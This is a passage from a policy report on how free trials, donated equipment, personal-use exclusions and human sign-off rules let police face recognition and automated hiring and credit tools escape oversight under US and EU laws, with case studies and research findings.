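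A second app became public in June 2026 through an internal privacy assessment by the Department of Homeland Security. An officer scans someone's face in the street, and the app compares it with more than 250 million government records, including visa files. It then shows either an instruction not to detain the person or a code for getting more information from ICE. The department keeps the photographs for 15 years and acknowledges in the assessment that some may be of US citizens, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

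The assessment gives September 2025 as the app's launch date, so officers may already have been using it for months. Its likely users are the roughly 1,300 police agencies in a federal programme that lets local officers arrest immigrants during their ordinary work, but the number that actually use it is unknown. The department would not tell NPR how officers use it, and Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project said it was unclear whether they need any suspicion before scanning someone.

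There is no good public record of an officer using either app in a city that bans face recognition. Cities with bans are probably less likely than most to have joined the programme. If one did join, its ban would have to apply to an officer who is paid by the city but enforces federal law with a federal app. San Francisco's wording would be especially awkward to apply, because federal software on a federal phone is not "City-issued". A city can avoid the question by refusing to join the programme, if its state allows it to.

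## Free trials, donated equipment and personal use, 2020 to 2026

The federal face recognition apps are free for local police, and in many cities a free tool can avoid review because oversight often begins when a department asks for money. A company can therefore lend or give its product to officers without any public decision. Other laws base their exemptions on purpose instead of price and do not cover people who use AI in their private lives.

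### Rules that begin with a purchase

Purchases are convenient to check because a city council already controls the budget and often votes on large contracts, and a contract leaves a dated record. Purchasing staff can add a privacy question to the ones they already ask about price and security. A free trial may produce no contract for them to review. According to EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group), police in many places do not have to submit trials to anyone outside the department.

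A law can instead require approval for getting or using a tool, whatever it costs. ACLU of Massachusetts' *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties*, a sample ordinance for cities, requires a council vote before a department acquires or borrows surveillance technology, "whether or not that acquisition is made through the exchange of monies". It also requires a vote before the department applies for a grant, accepts a donation, uses an old tool for a new purpose or signs an agreement to share a tool. The national ACLU proposed a similar text in 2016. In *New CCOPS on the Beat*, DeGroff and Cahn (2021) counted 15 local and regional governments that regulated the acquisition or use of surveillance technology by the end of 2020. The San Francisco Administrative Code follows the sample closely and covers technology acquired "without the exchange of monies or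 other consideration".

The clause on grants matters because a grant often covers only the early costs. In Sumner, Washington, a $50,000 grant covered the first year of Flock Safety licence plate cameras, after which the city owed about $39,000 a year, according to EFF. Under the sample text, Sumner's council would have voted before the city applied for the grant, when no officer yet relied on the cameras.

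San Francisco's law covers free accounts, but someone still has to apply it. The San Francisco Office of Contract Administration's *OCA Technology Purchasing Guidebook* tells departments to develop a surveillance policy "prior to contract execution". Purchasing staff are the most likely to notice that a policy is missing, but an officer who signs up for a free account on a website never deals with them.

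### Clearview's free accounts

For a time before March 2020, Clearview AI let almost any police officer who asked try its face search for free. In 2021 BuzzFeed News published a list of 1,803 publicly funded agencies whose staff had used or tested it, running almost 340,000 searches in total. Clearview emailed officers directly, gave most of them 30 days of unlimited searches and told them to "run wild". Slack and Dropbox sell office software in a similar way, hoping that employees who like it will persuade their employers to pay for it.

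An unnamed source supplied the data, and Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed it. BuzzFeed News contacted every agency on the list: 337 confirmed that staff had tried the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not answer. The denials are weak evidence, because 69 organisations first denied any use and then discovered some. Officials at 34 organisations said they had found staff using Clearview without approval. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, had insisted that "our officers can't sign up for something like that on their own". He then learned that several had signed up and used it to investigate threats against schools. In Tacoma, Washington, one officer's "trial" lasted a year and included nearly 800 searches.

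Some departments used their Clearview trials as intended, to test the software. Police in Leawood, Kansas, ran 50 searches and decided not to buy it. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, searched for two people he knew, got no matches and concluded that it did not work as advertised. Clearview was telling officers that its software was "100% accurate across all demographic groups", and a department that could not test it would have had to rely on that claim.

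A full review would also take longer than most trials. The sample ordinance requires an impact report, a use policy, a community meeting and then a council hearing at least 45 days after the department submits its documents, so a department would wait more than six weeks to start a four-week trial. A lighter rule could let staff test a tool on their own photographs and require approval once they search for a suspect. Under that rule, Tacoma would have needed approval for its year of investigations, but Leawood would not have needed it for its evaluation.

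Clearview had an ordinary commercial reason to give its product away, so the data do not show that it did so to avoid review. The best evidence that price mattered comes from Alameda, California, where an officer warned a Clearview founder in 2019 that the department faced "an uphill battle" to get a paid contract approved. The council banned face recognition that December, but officers went on using Clearview until at least February 2020. City officials said the free trials had made the use hard to track. The searches made after the ban look like a breach of it rather than a lawful way around it. Still, a refusal to pay would normally have denied officers access, and the free trials had already given it to them. According to DeGroff and Cahn, Berkeley's police chief addressed the same risk in July 2020 with an order that prohibited Clearview by name.

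Federal agencies knew little more about what their staff were using. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used face recognition in criminal investigations, and all fourteen used systems owned outside the federal government. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) found that only one of them knew which outside systems its employees used. CyberScoop identified that agency as Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and reported that ten federal agencies had used Clearview. The outside systems included those of state and local police, so the finding covers more than free trials.

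GAO told the other thirteen agencies to track which outside systems their staff used and to assess the risks. By March 2026, eleven had a way to track use. Secret Service agents, for example, must now enter the system's name and owner and the date of the search in their incident records. Because the search itself triggers this duty, it applies whether agents got access through a purchased subscription, a free trial or a favour from a neighbouring police force. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives still had no way to track use, because the Justice Department had put its final policy on hold.

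Four of the thirteen agencies told GAO that they no longer used outside face recognition or had no plans to use it. One was the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service, which had not used any since it began requiring a director's approval. Perhaps some of the earlier use was so casual that having to ask was enough to end it. But agencies had also become warier of the technology, and GAO did not try to separate the effect of the approval rules from that of the wariness.

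### A duty that did not depend on price

Australia's privacy code for government agencies already applied to free tools. It requires a privacy impact assessment for every project with a high privacy risk. Between November 2019 and January 2020, Clearview gave free trials to members of a unit against child exploitation led by the Australian Federal Police (AFP). Members uploaded pictures of suspects and victims without making an assessment. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), ruled that the AFP had broken the code (OAIC, *AFP ordered to strengthen privacy governance*, 2021).

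The officers told the regulator that the trial was limited and that the need to find offenders and remove children from harm outweighed the risks. The regulator answered that they should have made the assessment anyway. iTnews' *Australian Federal Police restricts free software trials after Clearview AI* reported that ten people had registered, that the unit kept no records of access, and that nobody outside its command knew about the trial. Police spokespeople at first denied it. So although the duty applied from the first upload, the regulator could enforce it only after the trial had ended and become public.

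Clearview argued that it did not carry on business in Australia. The regulator replied that the free trials were meant to win paying customers, and that it was "immaterial" that no Australian police force had become one, according to iTnews' *Cop-used Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy, investigation finds*. Clearview also said that its turnover was below $3 million, the threshold under which Australian privacy law exempts many small businesses, but offered no evidence. In Canada, the federal police had used both paid and trial accounts, as CJME reported. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *RCMP’s use of Clearview AI’s facial recognition technology violated Privacy Act* (2021) concluded that the force's hundreds of searches were unlawful.

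In the United States, the bans that Clearview accepted in its 2022 settlement cover "paid or free access", according to the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*. They also cover government employees who are not acting in their official capacity, which matters because Clearview had encouraged officers to try the software on friends and relatives.

Since March 2020, Clearview had required a superior's approval for a trial and an administrator to monitor use. It introduced these rules after press coverage and as lawsuits accumulated, so they are not evidence of what a law on free trials would have achieved.

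### Refused contracts and private gifts

A council that controls only the money can refuse to pay for a tool but cannot switch it off. In May 2025 Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 contract extension for Flock Safety's licence plate cameras, after weeks of protest about data reaching federal immigration officers. According to EFF, Mayor Mike Johnston's office kept the cameras running while a task force reviewed them. In *The “Free Trial” Police State*, Nott calls the review a loophole that kept the system going without a valid contract.

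The council had voted on the question, but residents had to start a second campaign to get the cameras turned off. Johnston's office could say it was reasonable to review a system the police already use before dismantling it. Under the sample ordinance, the mayor would probably have needed another vote, because the ordinance requires approval for the use of a technology and for new agreements with its supplier, even if no money changes hands.

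In Fall River, Massachusetts, the police themselves decided not to pay for ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that listens for gunfire. It cost $90,000 a year and often gave false alarms. The company then provided it free, and the police went on using it. EFF describes companies doing this in the hope that funding will be found later. Free access gave Fall River time to reconsider without paying, while the police did not have to learn to work without the product. Neither case shows a company designing its offer around a surveillance law, but both show that a vote on the price may not settle whether the police use the product.

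Private donors can also pay. Chris Larsen, a billionaire, gave $9.4 million for the San Francisco police's Real-Time Investigation Center, which combines feeds and data from many surveillance tools. Nott reports that the centre moved into offices sublet from Larsen's company, Ripple. EFF presents gifts like this as a way to get equipment without public oversight, but in this case the elected supervisors passed two ordinances that waived competitive bidding for more than $9 million of donated equipment and technology, according to Citizen Portal's *San Francisco Approves $9 Million Police Surveillance Expansion Amid Civil Liberties Concerns*. The gift removed the comparison with rival suppliers and most of the need to weigh the centre against other public spending.

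The Atlanta Police Foundation, a charity, buys equipment for the city's police. Journalists and researchers sued for its records, and a Georgia court ruled that public records law applies to some of its purchases.

Larsen had also backed Proposition E, the ballot measure that loosened San Francisco's review of police technology. EFF dates it to March 2025, but it was on the ballot of 5 March 2024 (San Francisco Department of Elections, *Proposition E*, 2024). It passed by 120,529 votes to 102,288 (Ballotpedia, *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*). Supporters argued that oversight delayed useful technology (KQED, *Proposition E*).

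The measure keeps the city's wording on free acquisition but weakens its effect on the police, because a 30-day trial could now begin and end long before any vote. That ordinance no longer requires a surveillance policy for drones or for public cameras that the police chief approves.

### Private purposes

Price matters much less in the EU AI Act, which covers providers "whether for payment or free of charge", apart from an exemption for free and open-source software. Purpose matters more, because the Act's duties for deployers do not apply to people who use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, similarly does not cover what a person does in "a purely personal or household activity".

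Without these exclusions, someone who kept a list of friends' birthdays would have to justify it under privacy law, and a family that used AI to make a joke video of an uncle would have to meet a deployer's duty to disclose it. Few people could meet such duties, and officials would have to look into private homes to check whether they had. But the exclusions also cover harmful uses. The Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, but a man who makes a fake video of his neighbour out of spite is not acting professionally, so he has no duty under the Act to label it. The neighbour would have to rely on other laws, such as those on harassment or defamation.

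European courts have read the word "purely" strictly. In *Ryneš* (2014), a man had put a camera on his house to protect his family after someone broke its windows. The camera also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The EU's Court of Justice held that watching a public space was not a purely household activity, so privacy law applied.

The same reasoning could apply to public face-search sites such as PimEyes, where anyone can upload a stranger's photograph and see where else that face appears online. A person who looks up a blind date has a private motive, but the search processes a stranger's face through a commercial service, so it is debatable whether it counts as purely personal. The company that runs the site has a weaker claim to either exclusion. Under the GDPR's introductory text, the regulation still applies to whoever provides the means for household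 processing, and the AI Act separately bans systems that build face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet. Regulators can therefore pursue one company instead of its many users, though this is difficult if the company operates from abroad.

The Utah Legislature's *Governmental Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) defines a face recognition system to exclude those that consumers use for private purposes and any that is "available for use, free of charge, by the general public". Utah Code's *Government Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) keeps both exclusions. The 2021 law as enacted does not ban state agencies from accepting free trials, although BuzzFeed News reported that year that the bill would.

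Police in Utah must tell prosecutors in writing if they used a face recognition system in a case, and no government body may use one to pursue a civil immigration violation. Neither rule covers a search on a site that is free to everyone. Legislators may have wanted to avoid regulating ordinary photo apps, but the law's duties fall on government bodies, so the effect is to exempt officials who use a free public site. A site that shows matches for free but charges for the links to them would be hard to classify. There is no well-known case so far of an officer using this gap in the wording.

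The law's main restriction also covers only searches of pictures that government bodies took themselves, such as driving licence photographs. It does not cover searches of images copied from the web, whether or not the agency pays for the searches.

### Ordinary phones and chatbots at work

City ordinances have to distinguish an employee's phone from the surveillance tools it can run. San Francisco, Berkeley and the small California city of Sebastopol all make exceptions for ordinary phones. Sebastopol's municipal code exempts a mobile phone that "has not been modified beyond stock manufacturer capabilities", whether the city bought it or the employee owns it.

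This condition would exclude a phone with a special scanner attached from the exemption, but almost any unmodified phone can open a face-search site. The exemption applies to the device, and Sebastopol's definition of surveillance technology separately includes face recognition software, so the better reading is that the search is still covered. The search could be hard to prove, however, because the city may have no record of it if an officer uses a personal phone and a personal account.

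Staff of any employer can use a consumer chatbot for both personal and professional tasks. A teacher who plans a holiday with a chatbot is outside the AI Act's deployer duties, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. If she uses the same account to write a report on a pupil, she is acting professionally and the exclusion no longer applies. It is less clear who then becomes the deployer. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body using a system "under its authority". A school that tells staff to use a chatbot fits this definition easily, but one that has forbidden it, or does not know about it, has a good argument that the teacher alone is the deployer.

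Privacy law usually gives the employer less leeway. If a nurse in an American hospital pastes a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account, HIPAA still applies to the hospital, and a consumer account lacks the contract the law requires. To prevent this, a hospital could buy a healthcare version that comes with a contract and records of use, and forbid all others. But the hospital receives no invoice for a free account, and its managers may believe, as the captain in Chula Vista did, that staff cannot sign up on their own.

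## Laws on automated decisions and the human who signs off, 2018 to 2026

Most software that helps to choose employees, tenants or borrowers produces a score or a recommendation, and a person then signs off on the result. Laws on automated decisions cover the software only if it contributes enough to the decision, and each law has its own word for "enough". An employer that knows which AI tools its staff use may therefore still be unsure whether a law covers those tools. It can sometimes move outside such a law by giving a recruiter a larger role in the decision, without changing the software.

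### One rejected applicant under four laws

Suppose a company buys software that scores résumés from 0 to 100. A recruiter opens an application that scored 41, reads it for ten seconds and rejects it. The recruiter is free to override the score but rarely does.

The GDPR has the narrowest wording. Since May 2018, its Article 22 has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, but they must normally let the person ask for a human to step in. In 2018 guidelines, European privacy regulators rejected the literal reading of "solely", under which any human involvement would take a decision outside the article. They said that a reviewer must have the authority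 and competence to change the decision, and that a company cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The ten-second reading probably fails this test, though the applicant would first have to find out about it.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase to cover employers that rely on the software's score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, regardless of how long a recruiter spends on the résumé.

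California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decisions in 2025. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Our recruiter has the authority but is unlikely to have analysed much in ten seconds. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply.

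Colorado's test is the broadest. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or health care. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Software that meets this test is covered even if a human reviews its output.

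| Law | Deciding words | Ten-second reading | Twenty-minute review by someone who often disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | "based solely on automated processing" | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| New York City | "substantially assist or replace" | Covered if the score outweighs every other criterion | The same test, so it still depends on the weights |
| California privacy rules | "substantially replace" | Probably covered | Not covered |
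| Colorado | "materially influence" | Covered | Covered if the score affected the outcome |

New York's test is the easiest to avoid on paper. Suppose a hiring policy weights the score and a degree equally. Because the score does not outweigh every other criterion, the employer can conclude that the law does not apply. But if 95 of 100 applicants have a degree, the score alone determines how those 95 rank against one another. The city's rule does not specify whether "weighted" refers to the weight stated in the policy or the effect on the result.

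New York also does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply. According to the department's guidance, this is because a candidate is someone who has already applied for a specific job. An employer could therefore use unaudited software to choose whom to invite, and audit only the software it uses to assess the people who respond.

Besides the privacy rules, California employers are subject to regulations under the state's employment discrimination law. Since October 2025, these have covered any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one, so they apply to the résumé software no matter how carefully the recruiter reads the résumés.

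### The credit score that became a decision

The most important ruling on the word "solely" arose from a loan refusal in Germany. A lender refused credit to a woman whom the EU's Court of Justice called OQ, after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what information it held and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described in broad terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The privacy regulator in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ sued, and the court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

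On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will pay. They also relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that lenders refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score.

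The judges then considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22 because it had refused nobody. OQ could not use the article to get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court concluded that this reading would risk circumvention of the article and leave "a lacuna in legal protection". It did not accuse SCHUFA of arranging its business to create that gap, and credit agencies had been selling scores to lenders for decades before the GDPR.

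After the judgment, a credit agency's legal position depends on how its customers use its scores. If one bank follows the score almost automatically and another gives it little weight, the same calculation may be an automated decision for the first bank's applicants but not for the second's. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. That was only a partial answer, because a lender can draw strongly on a score without relying on it alone.

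The German government proposed a new section of its data protection law in 2024 to set conditions for scoring, but parliament did not pass it before the 2025 election ended the legislative term. SCHUFA announced a simpler score, based on twelve criteria, that people could calculate themselves. The judgment may have sped up this change, but the company had for years been under public pressure to explain its scores and already offered an online simulator.

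The court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must see the disputed information and weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

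It is unclear how far the SCHUFA reasoning applies to hiring. A software supplier usually scores applicants on the employer's instructions, and the employer can demand an explanation from the supplier, so the gap in legal protection that concerned the judges is smaller. The ruling would fit better if an independent company sold the same ready-made score for a worker to many employers.

### New York's missing audits

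New York City's law took effect in 2023, and the city began enforcing it that July. Before using a covered tool, an employer must have it tested for bias by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. In one of the city's examples, software selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 52 per cent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 44 per cent. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84.

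Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a bad result may keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate.

To find out how many employers complied, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers as job seekers would. The students searched in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with New York vacancies at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

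The figures do not show that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. An employer for which no audit was found may use no such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be looking for an auditor, have paid for an audit and kept it private, have emailed its notices to applicants, or have posted everything on an obscure page. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it and need not publish its reasoning.

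The researchers then wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had chosen not to use automated tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply, though it used them elsewhere. The 23 denials are harder to interpret, because a company with no software and a company with a carefully worded hiring policy would have sent the same answer.

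In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, said he had heard that some employers had stopped using their AI tools. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, said many were using a loophole that exempts a company if it can claim some human involvement. Her explanation is plausible, but there is still no good public record of an employer giving its recruiters more to do, or its software less weight, because of the law.

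Self-selection also affects the existing audits. Nearly all of those that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have kept their audits private or decided that the law did not cover them. Employers have good reason to be careful about publishing, because an audit can help someone suing for discrimination, and no federal rule protects companies that publish one. By comparison, the city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 a violation, with a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

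Researchers who later tried to collect every public audit had found 116 by early November 2024. That is more than the students found, but one company can account for several audits, and it is still unknown how many employers should have one.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 had been "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring software, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Timko and Schmidt work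 for a consultancy that performs bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the findings they report are the Comptroller's.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as the independence of the companies' auditors and the quality of the data. All 32 had published audits, so the review covered only employers that had accepted that the law applied to them and missed any that had wrongly decided it did not.

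Complaints are a poor way to find such employers. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, and is even less likely to know whether the company gave the score more weight than the interview. The department told Columbia News Service in 2024 that it had received no complaints. In its reply to the Comptroller, it cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but an agency that waits for complaints would be unlikely to find such evidence.

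Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could help settle disputes about coverage, because an inspector who watches a recruiter at work can see how much the score counts. But the department declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

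### How the drafts became narrower

The department's first draft of its rule, in September 2022, would have covered a score that an employer used to "overrule or modify" a conclusion. The final rule of 2023 kept only "overrule". If a recruiter likes an applicant but moves the application from "interview" to "maybe" after seeing a score of 41, the draft would have covered that use of the score. The final rule probably does not, unless the score also outweighs everything else.

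Employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups commented on the drafts. The department said it had changed the definition "to ensure greater focus" but did not record who had asked for which change. Some revisions broadened the law instead. The final rule dropped a condition that would have limited the law to software refined through particular testing methods.

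Workday, a large supplier of human resources software, promoted a narrower test in several states, under which a law would cover a tool only if it was a "controlling factor" in a decision. The Record reported in 2024 on the company's role in shaping bills around the country. California's Assembly Bill 331 of 2023 used the same words, but neither it nor its successor, Assembly Bill 2930, became law. Under such a test, the law probably wouldn't cover software if a recruiter gave its score modest but real weight. Workday has an interest in a narrow test because its customers are employers who would have to comply, but a supplier also knows better than most legislators how varied these tools are.

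In November 2024, California's privacy agency released a draft that covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. Business groups objected to the cost. Some state legislators questioned whether the agency had the power to regulate AI so broadly, and in April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom urged it to avoid burdening the state's technology industry. In May the agency narrowed the draft by removing "substantially facilitates". It estimated that its revisions would cut businesses' first-year costs for the automated-decision rules from $834 million to $143 million. The revisions also removed whole subjects, such as some kinds of advertising, so the change of wording explains only part of the saving.

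When Colorado's legislators replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, they narrowed what the law requires more than what it covers. The 2024 act applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning that they assisted in making it and could change its outcome. It required companies that used these systems to assess the systems' impact and take care to prevent discrimination. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state. According to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, conceded that the original had been "pretty aggressive".

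Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed its replacement on 14 May. A bipartisan legislative committee had recommended the changes, and the new law no longer requires impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The new law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay them (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

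The remaining provisions of the Colorado law mostly give rights to the person affected. An employer must give notice that it uses the software. If it rejects an applicant, it has thirty days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant may then ask the employer to correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to provide a human review. The reviewer must have training, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". In Colorado the employer owes the applicant this review after the software has influenced the outcome, whereas in California a human reviewer can take software outside the privacy rules.

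The Colorado law still exempts a tool that someone uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review, which gives employers a reason to replace scores with written summaries. A summary that lists an applicant's previous jobs would easily fit the exemption. A summary that mentions "limited leadership experience" looks more like a judgment, and a related exemption excludes systems that produce an inference that materially influences the outcome. The attorney general may issue rules with examples of material influence, and these should include a summary of this second kind.

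General chatbots are also exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid this. A recruiter who pastes fifty résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best five clearly intends that use, so the exemption should not protect the employer. The developer has a stronger defence, because its duties depend on how it advertised and sold the product.

### Whether a human reviewer removes the risk

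The laws that exempt reviewed decisions assume that a reviewer will catch the software's mistakes. Several experiments, some on hiring, have tested that assumption.

Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from simulated AI systems. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an AI without racial preferences. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90 per cent of cases. Some followed the biased recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant. The participants were not professional recruiters, and the highest figure comes from severe bias that an employer might notice, so the study is better evidence that people can fail to correct biased software than of how often recruiters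 do.

In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 résumés with the help of a better AI, a worse one or none. Those with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and accepted the AI's recommendation more often, while recruiters with the worse AI stayed alert and learned when to ignore it. If this holds in ordinary offices, reviewers will miss a larger share of the software's errors as it improves.

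Other findings cast doubt on the idea that people trust machines too much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than identical advice from a human expert. This does not show that people check the advice. An official who defers equally to a colleague and a computer will still pass on the computer's errors.

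Reviewers who disagree with an automated recommendation may not improve the result. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for service workers. Managers who overrode the test's recommendations more often hired employees who left sooner. The managers may have had information the test lacked, but on average they did not use it to make better choices. The study measured how long employees stayed, not whether the test treated groups fairly, so an override justified as protection against discrimination could still count as a mistake.

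The experiments suggest that the ten-second reading removes very little risk and that a longer one helps only under some conditions. California's requirements of knowledge, analysis and authority are sensible, but a recruiter could meet all three and still accept nearly every score. A high rate of agreement could mean either that the software is good or that nobody is checking. An employer could find out which by adding some deliberately wrong scores to the queue and counting how many its recruiters catch, much as the experimenters did. None of the four laws requires this. Without such a check, companies can easily add a reviewer just to satisfy the law, and Yew and colleagues predict they will do so to escape the EU AI Act.

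### The employers' case for a narrower test

Nearly all office software "assists" a decision in some sense. A recruiter may sort applications by date, search them for "forklift licence", or total test marks in a spreadsheet. Colorado's legislators chose a broad test and then had to exempt calculators, spell-checkers, databases and some spreadsheets by name. Employers argue that a test covering only tools they really rely on needs fewer exceptions and saves them from auditing tools that hardly affect decisions. The cost of auditing falls most heavily on small employers, who may have too few applicants for a meaningful audit using their own data and must then rely on other employers' data or on test data.

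Strict legal requirements for hiring software may also push employers back to methods that nobody audits. Schulman's clients included companies in fields such as investment banking, where hiring has often run through alumni networks and word of mouth. The clients had hoped AI would bring them candidates they would not otherwise have contacted. No law requires an employer to publish the selection rates of its human recruiters. If, in a hypothetical case, software with an impact ratio of 0.84 replaced recruiters whose ratio would have been 0.70, a law that drove out the software would make hiring less fair. Whether software usually has the higher ratio is unknown, partly because employers that decide they are outside the law don't have to publish their figures.

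A narrower test can also encourage good practice. If careful review exempts a company from the rules, the company has a reason to train recruiters and let them disagree with the software, which it would not have if the rules applied either way. This is the best argument for California's wording, which defines what the reviewer must do. It gives little support to New York's wording, because an employer there can avoid the law by adjusting the weights in a policy without anyone reading a résumé more closely.

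Employers add that discrimination is unlawful whether or not a special law covers their software. Courts have begun to apply that principle to suppliers too. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40, sued Workday after applying without success for more than a hundred jobs through its platform. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The judge reasoned that a legal distinction between software and human decision-makers could gut the discrimination laws. But applicants must suspect the software before they can bring such a lawsuit, and most receive only a rejection.

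## The exemptions of the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

Under the EU AI Act, a company that makes software for scoring job applicants has serious duties only if several conditions hold. The software must meet the Act's definition of an AI system, and its use must be on a list of high-risk uses. The company must not have concluded, under a filter in the Act, that the software poses little risk, and the software must not fall under a carve-out. The European Commission's 2021 draft contained the definition, the list and a carve-out for military systems. During the negotiations, national governments and the European Parliament added the filter and the carve-outs for research, open-source software and national security.

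In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed many of the Act's duties and added two bans. It left these exemptions unchanged, according to the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### The definition, the list and the filter

The 2021 draft defined AI partly by a list of techniques that included statistical methods, so it arguably covered a sales forecast in a spreadsheet. The final definition replaced the list with a test of whether a system infers its outputs, and the Act's introductory text excludes "simpler traditional software" and programs that only follow rules written by people. The change kept ordinary office software out of the Act, though nobody has found a clear line between traditional software and AI.

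The list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, among them hiring, education, credit, policing, border control and the courts. Providers of listed systems must manage risks, check their training data, write technical documentation and design the product so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The amendments delayed them to December 2027, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a pause, and the technical standards that would help providers comply were late.

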